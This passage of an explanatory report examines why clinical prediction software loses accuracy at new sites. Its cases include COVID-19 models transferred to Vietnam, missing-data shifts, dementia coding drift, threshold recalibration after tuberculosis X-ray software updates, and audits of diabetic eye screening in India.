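Hanoi's labels were less uniform than the others, because staff diagnosed some patients with rapid tests or did not record which test they used. This inconsistency probably wasn't the main problem, since the AUROC was only 0.49 even among patients with a PCR result.

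The design therefore cannot separate the effect of different patients from that of different equipment and recording. Researchers could separate them by testing the model on English intensive-care patients, including many with other serious infections. If the model also failed on those patients, the thermometers in Vietnam would be an unlikely explanation.

### What each remedy gained

Restricting the model to shared variables made it usable in Vietnam without local labels, but not accurate. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues then tried several ways to improve it.

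| Approach | Labelled patients from the test hospital | AUROC, Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English model, 14 shared variables | None | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| English model, other 11 variables filled in from English patients | None | 0.590 | 0.522 |
| English model, further trained at the other Vietnamese hospital | None | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| English model, further trained at the same hospital | 728 or 644 | 0.707 | 0.650 |
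| New model trained only at the same hospital | 728 or 644 | 0.664 | 0.662 |

To fill in the 11 missing variables, the researchers matched each Vietnamese patient to similar English patients and blended the English patients' values. This helped very little. The values came from other people, so they could not add new information about the Vietnamese patient.

Further training, also called transfer learning, adjusts the English model using local cases. The researchers used the earliest 40% of patients at each hospital, half to adjust the model and half to choose a new threshold. This required 728 labelled patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 644 in Hanoi. They tested the adjusted model on the remaining 60%, for whom the original model had AUROCs of only 0.562 and 0.489.

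In Ho Chi Minh City, starting from the English model worked better than training a new model from scratch, but in Hanoi it did not. Performance in Hanoi improved as much with labels from Ho Chi Minh City as with Hanoi's own. A hospital with few confirmed diagnoses might therefore benefit from a similar hospital's data, although these two hospitals were unusually alike. Both specialised in infectious diseases and used the same registry.

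Even the adjusted models had specificities of only about 33% to 42%, so staff who followed them would have isolated about 58% to 67% of uninfected patients.

The Vietnamese study did not test changing the threshold on its own. That change would have achieved little with an AUROC close to 0.5, because any reduction in missed cases would have brought a nearly equal increase in false alarms. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, had tested this remedy in England, where models transferred between the four hospital groups with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.92. They chose each new threshold using data from patients at the receiving hospitals, aiming for 85% sensitivity.

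| Receiving hospitals | Labelled patients used (with COVID-19) | Average sensitivity before | Average sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 23,132 (145) | 76% | 80% |
| Portsmouth | 7,579 (439) | 67% | 79% |
| Birmingham | 2,059 (93) | 71% | 88% |
| Bedfordshire | 236 (30) | 86% | 86% |

A new threshold leaves AUROC unchanged. Further training raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 and needed more labels, about 5,100 in Birmingham compared with 2,059 for the threshold. If a model already ranks patients well, setting a local threshold is the easier option, as it can be for tuberculosis X-ray software.

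Yang, Clifton and colleagues trained a model on patients from both countries, including 1,092 from Ho Chi Minh City. The best version, which combined many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.836 there. This is an encouraging sign that admission data can identify COVID-19 even among very ill patients, although the team had more variables and more local patients than in the transfer study. But specificity was only 16% at the threshold the team used, which they had chosen on pooled data in which Ho Chi Minh City supplied about 1% of patients. A threshold chosen on that hospital's own patients would probably have produced far fewer false alarms.

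### When the pattern of missing values changes

The 14 shared variables also had missing values, and hospitals differ in which patients they test. Zhou and colleagues define missingness shift as a change in the pattern of missing values while the patients, and the relation between their true values and the outcome, stay the same.

Suppose a model flags patients with a high result on one blood test. Hospital A tests all 1,000 of its patients. Of the 200 with a high result, 80 are ill, and of the 800 with a normal result, 16 are ill. Hospital B has identical patients but can afford to test only a random half of them. Its software fills in each missing result with the median from hospital A, which is normal.

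| | Hospital A: everyone tested | Hospital B: half tested |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 40% | 40% |
| Ill patients missed | 16 | 56 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 42% |
| Specificity | 87% | 93% |

At hospital B, an untested patient gets the same low score as one with a normal result. A clinician who sees only the score will be falsely reassured. A manager may be falsely reassured too, because every field contains a value, the median has not changed, and flagged patients are as likely to be ill as before.

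Checking the model only on patients with a test result would not reveal the problem. Hospital B has 500 such patients, of whom 48 are ill. The model flags 40 of those 48, so its measured sensitivity is still 83%. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) examined such mismatches in 600 simulated scenarios. When software filled missing values with averages after deployment, handling them any other way during validation gave a biased estimate of the model's performance. The paper recommends filling gaps the same way in development, validation and deployment.

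A developer can instead mark missing values for the model, since blanks can be informative, as in the Nigerian HIV records. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a head injury who cannot tell staff which medicines she takes. Her blank medication field is evidence that she may have a serious brain injury. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that marking missing values generally worked best for predicting bloodstream infections at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, but warned that the approach relies on the reasons for the gaps staying the same.

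In the example above, suppose hospital A had tested only patients who looked unwell, and 2% of the untested patients were ill. The model would learn that a blank test result means a 2% risk. At hospital B, where results are blank because tests are in short supply, the risk for patients with a blank is 9.6%, nearly five times as high.

Something similar may have happened in Hanoi. The decision-tree model can accept missing values, and when the researchers left them in, its AUROC was 0.427, worse than chance. Filling them with medians raised it to 0.478. This may be because missing values meant different things in Oxford and Hanoi records, but the researchers did not test this. Yang, Soltan and Clifton acknowledge that using medians may have discarded information about differences in access to care or recording practice.

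Zhou and colleagues derive a correction for linear models that needs no labels from the new site. It compares how often each input is non-zero at the two sites, but it assumes that values go missing at random, which is rare in clinical records.

### One diagnosis code, different meanings

Local retraining also depends on accurate local labels. PCR results provided a fairly consistent standard for COVID-19, but many models learn from the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. These codes can mean different things even within one country.

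Spoto, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia*, analysed the diagnosis codes of 1.83 million older Americans who had a hospital stay with a dementia diagnosis between 2016 and 2018. Depending on the state, 42% to 59% had a code for Alzheimer's disease and 6% to 16% had one for vascular dementia. Codes also tended to change over time from Alzheimer's disease to unspecified dementia, whereas one might expect doctors to narrow down a diagnosis. The researchers call this loss of clinical meaning diagnostic signal decay, and suggest that record software contributes by making it easier to carry forward an old code than to reassess the patient.

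They also compared the sequence of codes in each state with the national pattern. On a scale where 1 is a match, Florida scored 1.00 and Montana 0.77. But the national pattern may be wrong, and the researchers did not check the codes against patients' charts. Some of the variation could reflect real differences in disease or access to care.

*Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnosis codes with a classification based partly on memory and thinking tests in a national survey of 7,901 people. The codes identified 50% of the people the survey classified as having dementia. The share ranged from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in a southern region that includes Alabama and Mississippi, although the regional differences were not quite statistically significant. If 120 of every 1,000 older people in both regions had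 dementia, the codes would show about 43 in the first and 72 in the second. A model trained on codes from one region would estimate the wrong risk for the other, and retraining it on local codes would make it reproduce the local rate of missed diagnoses.

A code for a particular type of dementia was not necessarily a more reliable sign of dementia than an unspecified code. According to the survey, 59% of people whose only dementia codes were unspecified had dementia, compared with 53% of those who had only codes for particular types. The survey's classification is itself an algorithm's estimate.

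CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from the research group behind the signal-decay study, proposes adjusting each prediction for the quality of the patient's record:

adjusted risk = original risk × [1 + α × (SFI − SFI_ref) / SFI_ref]

SFI is the average of six measures, such as how specific and consistent the patient's codes are. SFI_ref is the reference average, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Developers need labels once for each condition to choose α, but not at every new site. The method improved predictions for six conditions in 3,550 synthetic datasets, but CLAI says the method still needs validation on real patients.

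For dementia, the best α was 2.5. At that value, the adjustment would halve the predicted risk of a patient whose record quality is 20% below the reference, for example from 30% to 15%. If her record is sparse because she has never been able to see a specialist, the adjustment could make her less likely to get the assessment she needs.

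## Tuberculosis X-ray software: updates, thresholds and limited laboratory capacity

In Vietnam, the COVID-19 model stayed the same while the patients, equipment and records around it changed. With software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the manufacturer can change the model even when a clinic's patients, X-ray machine and laboratory stay the same. A new version may rank patients better than the old one but give most of them higher or lower scores. If the clinic keeps its old threshold, it will send too many or too few people for laboratory tests.

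### From X-ray to sputum test

Asking about symptoms misses many tuberculosis cases, so programmes X-ray people who don't feel ill. In national surveys in Africa and Asia, 40% to 79% of people with infectious tuberculosis did not report classic symptoms such as a prolonged cough (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*). Programmes increasingly use software to read the X-rays because radiologists are scarce in many of the countries with the most tuberculosis.

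A radiographer takes a digital X-ray. The software, a neural network trained on labelled images, gives it an abnormality score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. People who score above the threshold give a sample of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) for a laboratory to test. Many programmes use Xpert Ultra, which detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. People below the threshold usually go home without a test, unless they have symptoms or a clinician overrules the software.

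The same score means different things in different products, and it is not a probability, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such patients are ill. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial products on the X-rays of 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.5, one product found 89% of the cases and two others found fewer than half. To find about 90% of the cases, one product needed a threshold of 0.48 and another needed 0.02.

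A programme therefore has to choose a threshold for its own product, low enough to find most cases but high enough for its laboratory to keep up.

### What WHO recommends

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has said that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends screening. This recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

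WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that users set the threshold. Its experts set three products to a sensitivity of 90%, compared them with human readers, and found little difference in accuracy. They also distinguished screening the public, where usually fewer than 5% of people have tuberculosis, from sorting patients who come to a clinic, where 10% to 20% do. Screening finds more early disease, which is harder to see on an X-ray, so the same product may need a different threshold for each use.

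In June 2025 WHO updated its position in a policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025). Six products had met its performance standards after an independent assessment, according to the announcement reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it wants people who screen positive to have a confirmatory test before treatment. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out in *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) that neither the guideline nor the policy statement sets a universal threshold.

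Manufacturers may change their software after it has been approved. WHO (2024) drafted requirements for manufacturers seeking prequalification, a form of quality approval, for their X-ray software. They would have to list each version, describe what changed and why, and justify relying on studies of earlier versions. In September 2026 WHO (2026) announced that it was extending prequalification to new tuberculosis screening technologies. A published history of changes would help programmes, but each programme would still have to check how an update affects its own patients' scores.

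### An update in Ho Chi Minh City

Between March 2019 and March 2021, Friends for International TB Relief X-rayed 30,135 people at mobile screening events in Ho Chi Minh City. A radiologist read each X-ray on the spot, and 3,231 people had a sputum test, mostly because the radiologist had seen signs of tuberculosis. Codlin and colleagues assembled the X-rays of 2,708 of those tested, 280 of whom had tested positive. The South Korean company Lunit then scored each of these X-rays with two versions of its software, 3.1 and 3.9, without knowing the test results.

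As in the Michigan comparison of two data routes, the patients were the same for both versions of the software, so any difference came from the software. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 overall. It rose more for people without tuberculosis (0.29 to 0.57) than for people with it (0.76 to 0.89).

| | Version 3.1, threshold 0.217 | Version 3.9, threshold 0.217 | Version 3.9, threshold 0.480 |
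|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged for a sputum test | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| People with tuberculosis missed | 27 | 10 | 27 |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |

If the threshold had stayed at 0.217, the new version would have led to 570 more tests and 17 more detected cases. That is one case for every 34 additional tests, compared with one for every six tests under the old version. Raising the threshold to 0.480 restored the old sensitivity, and the small remaining difference in specificity was not statistically significant.

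A programme with tests to spare might be glad to find those 17 people. But suppose the laboratory can process only 1,568 samples, the number the old version required. If staff tested people in order of arrival, they would reach 73% of the 2,138 flagged and find about 198 cases, 55 fewer than before the update, even though the new version is more sensitive. Staff could avoid most of this loss by testing the people with the highest scores first, which amounts to raising the threshold.

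This would not have been visible in the AUROC, which rose from 0.76 to 0.78 because the new version ranked patients slightly better, especially those who had had tuberculosis before. Most of the improvement was at thresholds that would find only 25% to 75% of cases, and few screening programmes would choose those thresholds. At 90% sensitivity, the new version was no better than the old one.

The threshold is a simple decision rule whose only input is the score. The update changed the distribution of scores, so its effect on the clinic is the same as that of an infrastructure shift. The software itself has no distribution shift, because an update does not change the X-rays it takes as input.

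Programmes may not realise that a software update requires them to do anything. Codlin and colleagues note that makers of laboratory tests usually rename an improved test, as when Xpert became Xpert Ultra, while X-ray software keeps its brand name through every version. They also found that developers had offered little guidance on what changes between versions. An update to the user interface alone is probably harmless, but a clinic cannot tell from a version number whether the scoring has also changed.

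The figures from Ho Chi Minh City do not show how much an ordinary screening programme's workload would grow. The comparison leaves out the nine in ten people screened who had no sputum test, most of whom had X-rays that looked normal. If the new version raised their scores too, some would have crossed the old threshold. For the same reason, Codlin and colleagues warn against using 0.480 as a threshold for actual screening.

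### When an update lowers the scores

An update to CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, moved the scores in the opposite direction. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 6 and 7 on X-rays of 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis. Some were clinic patients with symptoms, and the others came from a national survey in Lesotho, which tested only people who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, or who had refused an X-ray.

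| | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score (0 to 100) | 53 | 22 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Threshold for 90% sensitivity | 52 | 21 or 22 (the paper gives both) |
| Specificity at that threshold | 55% | 65% |

Version 7 was clearly better, provided that the programme more than halved its threshold. Nzimande and colleagues do not report how version 7 would perform at the old threshold, but Qin and colleagues tested it at a threshold of 50 in their South African sample and found a sensitivity of only 64%.

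An update that raises scores overloads the laboratory, and someone is likely to complain. If scores fall, the laboratory has less work and a larger share of its samples are positive, because only people with very abnormal X-rays still get a test. Managers could easily take the lighter workload and the higher share of positives as signs that the new version works well, and the programme would have no record of the extra missed cases.

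Nzimande and colleagues also found that the right threshold depends on the patient. Version 7 found 90% of cases at a threshold of 16 in people who had never had tuberculosis and 38 in those who had, because old scars raise the score. The corresponding thresholds were 29 for men and 7 for women. At a common threshold of 22, the software would find more than 90% of men with tuberculosis but less than 90% of women with the disease. Comparing AUROCs would miss this difference, because AUROC was 0.86 for both sexes. Chen and colleagues cite another study in which CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 98% in men and 88% in women.

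Using separate thresholds for different groups of patients may bring only small gains. In a Ugandan study cited by Chen and colleagues, thresholds specific to age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Separate thresholds also make the rules harder for staff to follow.

The threshold needed may also depend on the type of X-ray machine. Across five types, the version 7 threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39, but the data are limited. This threshold is the score that separates the lowest-scoring tenth of people with tuberculosis from the rest. The machine type with a threshold of 39 had only 17 cases, so one or two X-rays determined the result. Machine types also differed between the two countries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the machine from that of the patients.

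For similar reasons, a programme can't safely copy a threshold from a published study. To reach 90% sensitivity, version 7 of CAD4TB needed a threshold of 3 in Qin and colleagues' sample, about 21 in Nzimande and colleagues' sample, and 50 in an earlier evaluation that Qin and colleagues cite.

### Four ways to choose a threshold

Programmes can keep their initial threshold, change it when something goes wrong, adjust it in planned steps, or run a full calibration study.

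| Approach | Data needed | Effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it fixed | None | None | An update or a change in patients can alter who gets a test |
| React to problems | Complaints, or a count of samples waiting at the laboratory | A review when somebody raises a concern | Staff notice too many tests but not missed cases |
| Adjust in steps | Scores, referrals and test results, and a limit on daily tests | Regular reviews by someone who can analyse the data | Most people below the threshold have no test result |
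| Full calibration study | Test results from people at every score, including at least 138 confirmed cases | Thousands of X-rays and tests, and research staff | Slow and expensive |

A fixed threshold is usually the manufacturer's default. It can be reasonable for a few weeks while a programme collects its first data, but it may not suit the patients or the laboratory. In the Ho Chi Minh City comparison, 26% of people with tuberculosis scored below the default of 0.50 with the old version, and 10% did with the new version.

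Reacting to problems costs little more, but it is likely to raise the threshold over time, because overloaded laboratories will ask the programme to send fewer samples and nobody will ask it to send more on behalf of people the software missed.

The Stop TB Partnership describes a method for setting the threshold in its guide to the software. A programme starts screening with a provisional threshold and keeps adjusting it until the software reaches a target, such as a certain share of people referred.

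The most rigorous option is a full study. In 2021 WHO and the research programme TDR published a toolkit for one, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*. As Codlin and colleagues describe it, the programme first screens people without the software, to collect enough X-rays and test results to compare thresholds. Qin and colleagues used the toolkit to calculate the minimum number of confirmed cases needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points:

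n = 1.96² × 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of people have tuberculosis, a programme must test about 6,900 people to find 138 cases. At 30 tests a day, three days a week, this would take almost a year and a half. The programme could test fewer people by taking a random sample of those with low scores and weighting the results, as the HIV researchers did with lost patients. If it tests nobody with a low score, its results depend on assumptions about them. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of the Lesotho survey in which estimates of tuberculosis prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the researchers accounted for people who weren't tested.

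Errors in the reference standard affect the results of even a full study. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of household contacts in which one routine Xpert test per person found only 7 of the 23 cases present at the start.

A programme that saves its X-rays and test results does not have to repeat all this work after every update. It can run the new version on the stored images, as in Ho Chi Minh City, and look for the threshold that matches the old version's sensitivity. Without test results, it can still choose the threshold that flags as many of the stored X-rays as the old version did. This would keep the laboratory's workload steady but would not show whether the new version flags the right people. Either approach requires access to the new version before the switch. Chen and colleagues recommend fixing the version in use, testing a new one in parallel, and keeping the option to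 switch back.

### Adjusting in steps in Manila

Tondo, a district of Manila, has more than 650,000 people, about a third of them in extreme poverty. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, began screening there in May 2022 with an X-ray machine on a truck, and added version 7 of CAD4TB that October. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team set the software's threshold. The team devised its own method because it considered the WHO toolkit too demanding for many programmes and the Stop TB Partnership guidance short on practical instructions.

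Before the software arrived, the team's radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. To find the threshold at which the software would refer the same number, the team ran it on all 641 X-rays and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so the matching threshold was about 27. The team started with 25 to miss fewer cases and expected to raise it later.

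This step requires no confirmed diagnoses, so almost any programme with stored X-rays could do it. It also made the software more acceptable to staff, because their workload would stay about the same. But the software and the radiologists could refer the same number of people and still pick different ones. If the radiologists had been missing cases, matching their referral rate would not reveal it.

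The second limit was laboratory capacity. The laboratory could take at most 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer no more than about 35% of them. Fast results mattered because many people in Tondo move often for work, for example at the port, and might have left before a late result arrived. MSF bought two more Xpert machines during the project and hired a technician for each.

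After two weeks, the software had flagged 33 of 88 people (37.5%), above the limit. A threshold of 28 would have flagged 29 of them, so the team raised the threshold to 28. A sample of 88 is too small to distinguish a referral rate of 37.5% from one of 35%, but the change was minor and the team kept monitoring. Over nearly eight months at the new threshold, the referral rate was 32.6%.

Even if the referral rate averages below 35%, referrals can exceed the limit on some days. On days with 87 people, a rate of 32.6% gives an average of 28 referrals, but chance alone would push the number above 30 on nearly a third of those days. People referred because of symptoms would add to the load.

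The team next looked at how many cases it would miss if it raised the threshold further. It already had test results for people with scores above 28, so it could count the tests and cases above any higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Tests saved for each case lost, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
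| 50 | 854 | 291 | 17 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%), which the team considered unacceptable. The team raised the threshold to 32 at the start of July 2023.

Another Philippine project, described by Chen and colleagues, estimated a similar trade-off for a different product. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Both projects counted missed cases only among people with a test result, which excludes most cases that scored below the old threshold.

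Some MSF staff at first resisted making the screening less sensitive. Carnimeo and colleagues report that positivity rates for each range of scores helped persuade them, and that being able to adjust the threshold increased their confidence in the software. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo reports mixed views in the community on whether such "high-tech" tools are reliable.

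### Why the yield fell after the last change

In Tondo, the screening yield (the share of people screened who were confirmed to have tuberculosis) fell after the threshold rose from 28 to 32.

| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 7,994 | 5,658 |
| Flagged by the software | 2,608 (32.6%) | 1,396 (24.7%) |
| Tested | 2,585 | 1,377 |
| Positive | 392 | 239 |
| Positive share of those tested | 15.2% | 17.4% |
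| Yield | 4.9% | 4.2% |

If the yield had stayed at 4.9%, the team would have found about 277 cases in the second period, 38 more than it did. By the team's estimate, the higher threshold should have missed only 2% of cases, which would account for about six of the 38. Because that estimate is based on seven people, the true loss could by chance be about twice as large, but that would still leave most of the fall in yield unexplained.

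Chance could explain much of the rest, since a difference in yield of this size is just short of statistical significance. Tuberculosis may also have been less common among the people screened, because the truck visited different neighbourhoods or eight months of screening had already found many of the cases. Or ill people may have received lower scores than before, for example because more of them had early disease or something in the X-ray equipment had changed.

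The referral rate suggests that something besides the threshold changed. Of the people who scored at least 28 in the first period, 82% also scored at least 32. The new threshold should therefore have reduced referrals from 32.6% to about 26.7%, but they fell to 24.7%. With thousands of people screened, this gap is probably too large to be chance. Scores were somewhat lower in the second period, which could mean that the people screened were healthier or that a change in the equipment lowered everyone's score.

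To tell these explanations apart, the team would need to know how many people below the threshold had tuberculosis. After July, people with scores of 28 to 31 no longer got a test unless they had symptoms or a clinician referred them. The same rule had applied to people below 28 for most of the project. As in the hypothetical screening programme with partial verification, the records would look the same whether there were fewer cases or sensitivity had fallen.

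Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% for thresholds of 28 and 32. Raising a threshold can't increase sensitivity in the same group of people, so the two figures may refer to different groups or be in the wrong order. Either way, sensitivity calculated mainly from people who got a test will tend to be too high. In the first period, 5,386 people scored below 28. If 1% of them had tuberculosis, the software missed 54 cases and its sensitivity was 88%. If 0.2% did, it missed 11 and its sensitivity was 97%. Testing a random sample of people below the threshold would narrow this range, though the sample would have to be fairly large because few of them are ill.

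### What testing people with symptoms recovers

The Manila programme asked everyone about cough lasting at least two weeks, coughing up blood, fever, weight loss and night sweats. Anyone with one of these symptoms was to give a sputum sample, whatever their software score. Radiologists could also refer people the software had not flagged.

Testing people who have symptoms despite a low score still misses those with tuberculosis who score low and feel well. The number missed depends on what share of people with tuberculosis have no symptoms. That share was 26% in a 2016 national survey in the Philippines, 47.5% among the positive cases in the Ho Chi Minh City comparison, and almost 80% in a study from rural South Africa cited by Chen and colleagues. If 40 ill people scored below the threshold, testing those with symptoms would find about 30 of them at the Philippine rate, 21 at the Vietnamese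 rate and 8 at the South African rate. It would probably find fewer in practice, because people with early disease are more likely both to feel well and to have a normal-looking X-ray.

Staff request a sample from everyone with symptoms, whatever their score, so a programme can also calculate the software's sensitivity in this group without extra tests. The rest of the data do not allow this calculation. The programme could repeat it after an update to check whether the new version scores more of these cases below the threshold. The result would not apply to people without symptoms, for whom sensitivity is probably lower, but a clear fall among people with symptoms would be a reason to investigate. To use this check, a programme must record why each person gave a sample. Carnimeo and colleagues define yield to include cases found through symptoms, but their published percentages match the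 counts for people flagged by the software alone, so it is unclear how many cases the symptom questions added.

Some MSF staff accepted that any screening method misses people, and reasoned that the symptoms of anyone missed who has tuberculosis will persist and lead to a diagnosis later. This is often true, but the person may infect others in the meantime. The reasoning is also less reassuring in Tondo, where the team wanted fast results because people move away.

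## Eye screening in India: a local test before use and an audit afterwards

Tuberculosis programmes rarely learn which people who scored below the threshold were ill. Missed cases are easier to find in eye screening for people with diabetes, because the clinic can keep a photograph of every patient's retina and an expert can read it months later, whether or not the AI flagged it. Two programmes in India have checked their software this way.

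Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Specialists grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (when fragile new vessels grow). Vessels can also leak fluid into the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. Without treatment, about half of eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. Laser treatment or injections greatly reduce that risk. Programmes usually refer patients who have macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy, either of which counts as referable disease.

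### Rejected photographs in Thailand

An early warning about image quality came from Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying out a Google model. Nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist and waited up to 10 weeks for an answer, while the model could in principle give one in 10 minutes. But the model was designed to reject poor images, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses often had to take the photographs in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses also had to upload the photographs to a remote server, and one described screening only 10 patients in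 two hours because the internet was slow.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a sensitivity of 97% for the algorithm on photographs from Thailand's national programme, compared with 74% for human graders. This earlier test could not have predicted the rejections because it covered only the 25,326 images that were good enough to grade.

The Google team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's records, so that people travelled only if they needed to, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists re-read every image. The model found 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease and the specialists found 84.8%, according to Yuan and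 Lee (2022) in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. The programme referred 31.5% of all patients, some only because their images were ungradable or their vision was poor.

Some unreadable photographs are normal even in a rich country. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) describes a network around Paris in which 40 screening centres send images to seven ophthalmologists at a central reading centre. The ophthalmologists could not grade 9.8% of images on average. The network has a second reader grade 5% of photographs as a routine quality check.

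### Three products on the same photographs in north India

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of several products, run before one was chosen for a public clinic. Of the five companies invited, one declined. A product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The article calls this both a withdrawal and an exclusion.

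That left three products. Between March and June 2021, an optometrist photographed 250 people with diabetes at a primary health centre in Punjab and a hospital clinic in Chandigarh. At the health centre, staff sealed the windows of a room and seated patients in the dark for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen without eye drops. The companies had no direct access to the images and could not train on them.

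The abstract gives the products' sensitivity as 60% to 80% and their specificity as 14% to 96%. The 80% figure is probably a mistake, because the text gives 97.7%. The first product labelled 446 of 500 eyes as diseased, so a clinic using it would have referred nearly everyone, although the human grader found disease in only 133 eyes. The published results suggest that the product detected disease in 130 of those 133 eyes but also flagged 301 of 351 healthy ones.

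The third product did best overall, with a sensitivity of 68.4% (91 of 133 eyes) and a specificity of 96.0%. The team chose it even though its sensitivity was well below the 85% benchmark the FDA had set for another eye-screening product.

The local test was clearly worthwhile. It took a few months and 250 patients, and it ruled out a product with regulatory approval and another that could hardly distinguish healthy eyes from diseased ones. It was less informative about how the winning product would perform in use, for three reasons.

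First, the products reported severity in different ways, so the researchers compared them only on whether an eye had any retinopathy, but the clinic would need to know which patients to refer. Second, the reference standard was one ophthalmologist's reading. Another grader had disagreed with the ophthalmologist about at least 56 of the 250 people, although a senior specialist who re-read those images mostly agreed with the ophthalmologist.

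Third, the product changed after the test. The project's advisers recommended that the company train the software to grade severity, detect macular oedema and follow referral guidelines, which took about four months. The version used in the clinic therefore differed from the one the team had first tested, as happens when tuberculosis X-ray software is updated. The team checked the new version too.

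### Checking a reported sensitivity of 99.6%

From February to June 2022, the clinic, a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab, used the software on 343 patients. Two human graders independently read the photographs of all 686 eyes, and a specialist settled disagreements. These included the eyes of patients the software had cleared, so partial verification was not a problem.

Duggal and colleagues report that the software's sensitivity for retinopathy was 99.6% and its specificity 64.7%. This sensitivity is impossible given their own totals, because the graders found 189 affected eyes and the software flagged only 124. Even if all 124 were affected, sensitivity would be at most 65.6% (124/189).

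The figures make sense if whoever calculated them treated "no disease" as the positive result. The published "sensitivity" would then be the share of healthy eyes that the software correctly classified as healthy, and the published "specificity" would be the share of diseased eyes that it detected.

The graders could read 636 eyes. The published retinopathy rate of 28.9% works out to 184 of these, slightly fewer than the 189 given elsewhere in the article.

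| | Software: disease | Software: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders: disease | 119 | 65 | 184 |
| Graders: no disease | 2 | 450 | 452 |
| Total | 121 | 515 | 636 |

All four published measures follow from this table:

- 450 / 452 = 99.6%, published as sensitivity.
- 119 / 184 = 64.7%, published as specificity.
- 450 / 515 = 87.4%, published as the share of positive results that were right.
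- 119 / 121 = 98.3%, published as the share of negative results that were right.

The table is an inference, since the article gives only totals and percentages. But if the published labels are taken literally, the software would have flagged about 343 eyes rather than 124, including about 183 of the 184 diseased eyes and about 160 healthy ones.

If the inference is right, the software missed more than a third of eyes with retinopathy in the second phase, rather than one in 250. Duggal and colleagues write that sensitivity rose from 68.4% to 99.6% between the two phases, probably because of the extra training, and that specificity fell from 96.0% to 64.7%, perhaps because of cataracts. On the corrected reading, sensitivity went from 68.4% to 64.7%, a difference that could easily be chance, and specificity rose from 96.0% to 99.6%, so neither explanation is needed.

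Many of the missed eyes had only mild disease, which does not require a referral. The published figures for referable disease are more useful to the clinic, and they seem to be the right way round. The software caught 86 of the 109 eyes that needed a referral and missed 23, a sensitivity of 78.9%. Its sensitivity for macular oedema was only 26.5% (9 of 34 eyes).

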